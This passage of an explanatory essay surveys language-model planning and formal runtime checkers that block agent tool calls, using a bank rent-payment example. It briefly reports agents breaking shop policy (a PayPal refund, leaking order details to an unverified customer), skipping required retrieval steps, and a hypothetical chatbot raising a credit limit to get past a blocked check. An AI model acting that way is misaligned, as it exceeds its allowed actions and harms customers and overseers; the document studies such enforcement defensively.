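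A language model can also write the planner. In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) had language models write one program for each domain. The language model drafts a strategy in pseudocode, follows it on a few sample tasks, and corrects it when VAL rejects the resulting plans. It then turns the strategy into Python and debugs the program in a similar way. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the programs solved an average of 82% of the test tasks across 17 domains.

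A bank would then pay for the language model once per domain instead of once per request, and an engineer could read the finished program. Stein and colleagues manually checked the programs that had perfect scores and confirmed that they solve every task of the kind their benchmarks generate. *GenePlan* (2026) uses evolutionary search to improve such programs. The resulting plans scored 0.91 on average, against 0.93 for the planner Fast Downward, where 1 means matching the best plan found by any method. But the language model had great difficulty writing working programs when the domain file contained no meaningful names.

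### The language model proposes and critics check

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues proposed a loop in which a language model generates complete candidate plans and other programs evaluate them (*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, 2024).

1. A domain expert approves a planning model, which the language model may have helped to draft, and the user fills in gaps in the request.
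2. The language model proposes a plan.
3. Critics check the plan. Hard critics test its correctness, such as whether preconditions hold or the budget is sufficient. Soft critics judge matters such as style and may themselves be language models.
4. A controller combines the criticisms into the next prompt. The feedback can be as brief as "try again" or include every error and a suggested repair.
5. The loop ends when all the hard critics accept a plan or the attempts run out.

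Any plan that passes the checker is valid in the planning model, however weak the language model is. But a loop of proposing and checking plans succeeds only if the language model eventually proposes a valid one, whereas most classical planners will find a plan if one exists and they have enough time.

The next table shows how VAL would judge five proposals in the rent example, depending on the goal in the task file.

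| Proposed plan | Goal: rent-paid | Goal: rent-paid and funds-in-checking |
|---|---|---|
| link-card, schedule-card-payment | rejected at step 1, verified is false | rejected at step 1, verified is false |
| verify-identity, link-card | rejected, rent unpaid | rejected, rent unpaid |
| pay-from-checking | accepted | rejected, funds gone |
| verify-identity, link-card, schedule-card-payment | accepted | accepted |
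| verify-identity, raise-limit, link-card, schedule-card-payment | accepted | accepted |

The validator rejects the attempt to link a card before the identity check, whatever the goal. It accepts a plan that empties the account if the only goal is to pay the rent. It also accepts an unrequested increase in the credit limit, because it checks whether a plan works but not whether every step is necessary. A planner could flag the unnecessary increase by finding a plan that reaches the goal without it.

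Kambhampati and colleagues report that, with VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld tasks within 15 rounds, and 70% of tasks in Logistics, a domain about moving packages by truck and plane. They also applied it to a travel-planning benchmark with budgets and other everyday constraints, where the best earlier method had succeeded only 0.7% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Critics raised success rates about sixfold, but the system still failed to plan most trips.

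### The case that language models cannot plan

Kambhampati and colleagues designed this loop because they believed that language models can neither plan nor check plans reliably. In their view, the models retrieve something similar to plans they have seen, without working out how the actions interact. They suggested that people who claim otherwise often confuse knowledge about planning with an executable plan. For example, a language model's sensible advice about organising a wedding can pass for a plan because nobody checks it with a validator.

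Much of the evidence came from *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark of reasoning about actions and change. Kambhampati and colleagues report that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were executable and reached the goal. They also tested obfuscation, which replaces meaningful names with unrelated ones and makes no difference to a classical planner. On 600 Blocksworld tasks without a worked example, Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% with the usual names and none with misleading ones. GPT-4 solved 35% with the usual names and only one task with misleading ones. The models received the tasks in natural language, so unfamiliar notation doesn't explain these scores. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) explains that standard language models had done better with natural-language prompts than with PDDL.

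Misleading names also limited the loop with VAL, which reached only about 10% on the obfuscated tasks. Even though the critic can reject every bad plan, the language model may still fail to generate a good one.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that even if checking a plan is easier than finding one, this makes no difference to a system that retrieves answers instead of reasoning. When GPT-4 criticised its own attempts at colouring graphs, the results got worse because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

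They also argued that a system that takes the same time to produce each word can't be reasoning in a principled way. This argument is much weaker now that reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer.

### Language models that rival planners

Corrêa and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and much harder tasks. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while the new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks and can need more than 1,000 steps. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains and checked every plan with VAL. The language models had no tools, and each planner had 30 minutes per task. In the obfuscated version, random strings replaced all the names.

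| System | Solved, usual names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Language models can now plan, although it was fair to say in 2024 that they could not. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 already have successors, so current models can probably do more than the table shows.

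The results differed widely between domains, which the totals do not show. In Childsnack, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but in Rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

Gemini's reasoning also shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport behind the random names, but never the other four domains. This could have helped it recall solutions from training. However, with obfuscated names it solved seven fewer tasks across the four recognised domains and seven fewer across the other four, so recognition can't account for most of its success.

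Corrêa and colleagues attach several caveats to their results. They counted any valid plan as a success, however long it was. Language models are not guaranteed to produce valid plans or to find a plan when one exists, and no purely generative method is known to guarantee an optimal plan. The planners often needed only seconds on a single processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory.

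Language models sometimes find optimal plans where planners fail. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) used Blocksworld tasks whose optimal plan cost they could calculate with a formula. With one goal block in each tower, Gemini 3 Pro found optimal plans for tasks with more than 100 goal blocks, while LAMA failed or gave increasingly suboptimal plans from about 25 goal blocks. An optimal planner solved none of the tasks within its 60-second limit. But Gemini was inconsistent, solving about 58% of these tasks and only 21% optimally. With two interleaved goal blocks per tower, it solved about as many, but only 10% optimally, and the plan cost of its valid solutions was typically 25% to 35% above the optimum.

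Weaker models still depend heavily on names. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the predicates in Blocksworld. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the usual names to 40.0% when every predicate was renamed. Corrêa and colleagues found that even Gemini 3.1 Pro used far more reasoning on obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. A hybrid can make up for much of a weaker model's dependence on names. With the small model Qwen3-32B, *EvoPlan* (2026) solved 74% to 79% of renamed Blocksworld tasks, while direct planning by language models solved none.

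### Finding steps and seeing dead ends

Good overall scores can also hide a particular weakness. In July 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues, in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, analysed answers to 1,040 questions of eight types, such as whether an action is possible, what it changes and whether the agent can ever reach a certain fact. They compared statistical models that explain the answers by one or more underlying abilities. The model with the best balance of fit and simplicity had two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and gave the probability of a correct answer as

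p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Here b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each ability, and σ turns any number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the chance of a correct answer is 0.27.

With larger models and longer reasoning, language models got better at judging which actions are possible and what each one changes, but hardly better at identifying landmarks and what is reachable. Asking for landmarks explicitly helped some models and harmed others.

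A chatbot with this profile would correctly identify that link-card requires verification, but might fail to identify that paying from checking makes it impossible to keep the funds. Huang and colleagues tested only models with up to 27 billion parameters, so frontier models may not show this split.

A model that can write a good plan may still perform poorly when it acts step by step. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (October 2026) gave four older models 50 tasks in ordinary language, each with a hidden PDDL model. GPT-4o solved up to 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it wrote out a whole plan, but only 40% when it acted step by step through tools. The environment was no harder, because an agent could always have written the plan first and then executed it.

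The agents had tools for checking the current state, but used them before only 7.3% of their actions. They had been told that an impossible action would end the run, yet about two thirds of runs on solvable tasks ended that way. None of the four models tested was a reasoning model, so current agents may act more carefully.

### What an explicit model adds to a capable planner

A plan can be easy to check even when it is hard to find, because a validator only has to execute the steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and the validator VAL identified these failures. A language model is a less reliable checker. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used a second call to the same model to review each action before it ran. Impossible actions still ended 66% of runs on solvable tasks, compared with 67% without the reviewer. Adding the reviewer increased token use by 80% and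 raised the share of runs that exhausted their budget from 0.6% to 15%. The reviewer received the same history as the agent and couldn't look up the state, so it had no independent way to detect mistakes.

People can also inspect and correct the assumptions in an explicit model. If the bank's engineers notice that pay-from-checking has no effect for overdraft fees, they can add one, and the planner will account for the fees in every later plan. If a language model overlooks the same fees, the engineers have no list of effects in which to find the omission.

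A planner with an explicit model can also prove that a task is impossible, such as paying the rent and keeping the funds once the bank no longer accepts cards for rent. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, language models recognised an impossible task in only 32 of 360 runs, and usually attempted it.

The most important use for alignment may be as a place to put constraints. Suppose the bank adds a fact, customer-agreed, to the preconditions of the risky payment:

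```
(:action pay-from-checking
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (funds-in-checking)
                     (customer-agreed))
  :effect (and (rent-paid)
               (not (funds-in-checking))))
```

No action adds customer-agreed. Only a reply from the customer can make it true, so a plan can't rely on agreement the customer hasn't given. Even if rent-paid is the only goal in the task file, the planner now returns the card route unless the customer has agreed to the other payment. The constraint protects the customer when the goal leaves something out, but only because someone foresaw that the customer might not want the account emptied.

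### Checking each call before it runs

The same precondition can restrain a language agent that plans for itself, if a program stands between the agent and its tools.

1. The agent proposes a call.
2. The checker looks up the current facts in the bank's systems and the history of earlier calls.
3. It tests the call's preconditions and any rules about the order of events.
4. If they hold, the call runs. Otherwise, the checker blocks it and tells the agent which condition is unmet.

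If the chatbot calls link-card too early, the checker reports that the customer isn't verified, and the chatbot can run the identity check and try again. In the original rent model, the checker would allow pay-from-checking because that action's only precondition is that the account holds money. Checking the goal at the end of the run would reveal the problem only after the money had been spent. To catch it in time, the checker would need the new precondition, or would have to use a planner before each call to check whether the full goal will still be achievable afterwards.

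Rules about the order of events are written in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold at every moment or at some later one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, gives the example G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access), which means that, at every moment, an agent without authentication has no access to the data. Such rules can also detect when an agent gets the right result in the wrong way. In an example from *AgentLTL* (2026), an agent gives the same answer as a compliant one but never makes the retrieval calls that should support that answer.

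*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a checker called Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Developers write rules such as "before fetching an order, find the user by email, and make sure the order belongs to that user". Agent-C translates the rules into logic, and a solver checks whether a tool call the language model proposes would break any of them. If it would, the model has to generate another call. With open models, Agent-C can intervene while the model is still writing the call.

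Stating a rule in the prompt is less reliable. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account, although the shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. The policy was in the prompt, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still tried to send the money to PayPal. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

| | Followed the rules, no checker | Followed the rules, Agent-C | Tasks completed, no checker | Tasks completed, Agent-C |
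|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The perfect scores follow from the design, provided that the formal rules match the policy. The design also partly explains the rise in completed tasks, since a task counted as completed only if the agent obeyed the rules. Still, the results suggest that capable models often recover from a blocked call in customer service, a question Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had left open.

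A poor checker, however, can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. On the shop's tasks, Qwen3-32B completed 25.5% without a checker and 53.3% with Agent-C, but only 9.6% with DynaGuard, which uses a language model to judge whether an agent follows the policy. DynaGuard also failed to prevent some violations. In one conversation, the agent revealed order details to a customer who hadn't proved their identity.

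Mistakes in formal rules also cause problems. Suppose the bank's model wrongly requires limit-raised before schedule-card-payment. The checker would block a legitimate payment and report that the limit is too low. A helpful chatbot might then raise the customer's credit limit to get the payment through, a side effect that would not have occurred without the checker.

Formal checks add little delay. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) convert each rule in advance into an automaton, a machine that changes state with each event. The rule "verify before linking a card" needs only two states, verified and not verified, and the system checks a call by looking up the current state. On four benchmarks, the system was competitive with language-model judges and other safeguards, and its delay per call was orders of magnitude shorter. The rules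 are separate from the language model, so a bank could replace its chatbot and keep the rules.

Each rule is a contract that states what the agent must do and what its surroundings must provide. For example, the agent must keep refunds within an authorised limit, assuming that another service supplies the correct limit. If something goes wrong, people can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule or the assumption failed.

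Some rules can't be enforced by blocking individual calls. If the chatbot must notify the customer after every payment, no single call breaks the rule, because the notice could still come later. The system can report a missing notice only when the session ends.

### A learned simulator instead of a planning model

Someone has to write the rules for all these checks, which is difficult for web pages, terminals and desktop programs. A language model can instead learn to predict how such an environment will respond. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents a model trained on more than ten million recorded interactions with seven kinds of environment, including search engines, code repositories and Android phones. The model takes a description of the environment, the history so far and the agent's next action, reasons about the consequences, and then writes a prediction of the environment's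 response.

Before the chatbot paid the rent, a program could use such a simulator to predict the result, without anyone having to list the effects of pay-from-checking. The simulator might predict a message confirming the payment and a balance of zero, and another program could compare this prediction with what the customer wants.

The predictions aren't yet accurate enough for a safety check. The Qwen Team tested them on 2,170 cases, using a language model to compare each prediction with the real response and score its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The larger of their two models averaged 58.7 out of 100, compared with 58.3 for GPT-5.4. The larger Qwen model scored 68.5 on software engineering but only 37.8 on search, where the content keeps changing. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five criteria, although it matters most for a safety check, since a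 realistic message with the wrong balance could lead the check to approve a harmful payment. Even accurate predictions would cover only the actions someone asked about, whereas a planner can search a formal model and prove that no safe plan exists.

The Qwen Team used the simulator mainly to train agents, and errors do less harm in training. A developer can tell the simulator in ordinary language to produce conditions that rarely occur in practice, such as incomplete results or occasional failures. Search agents trained in such simulations scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for agents trained with a live search engine. A bank could use the same approach to train agents to handle declined cards and expired identity checks without touching a real account.

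Training in the simulator worked well only when the simulator had a sufficiently detailed description of the initial state. Without the account balance, for example, it can't predict whether paying the rent will empty the account.
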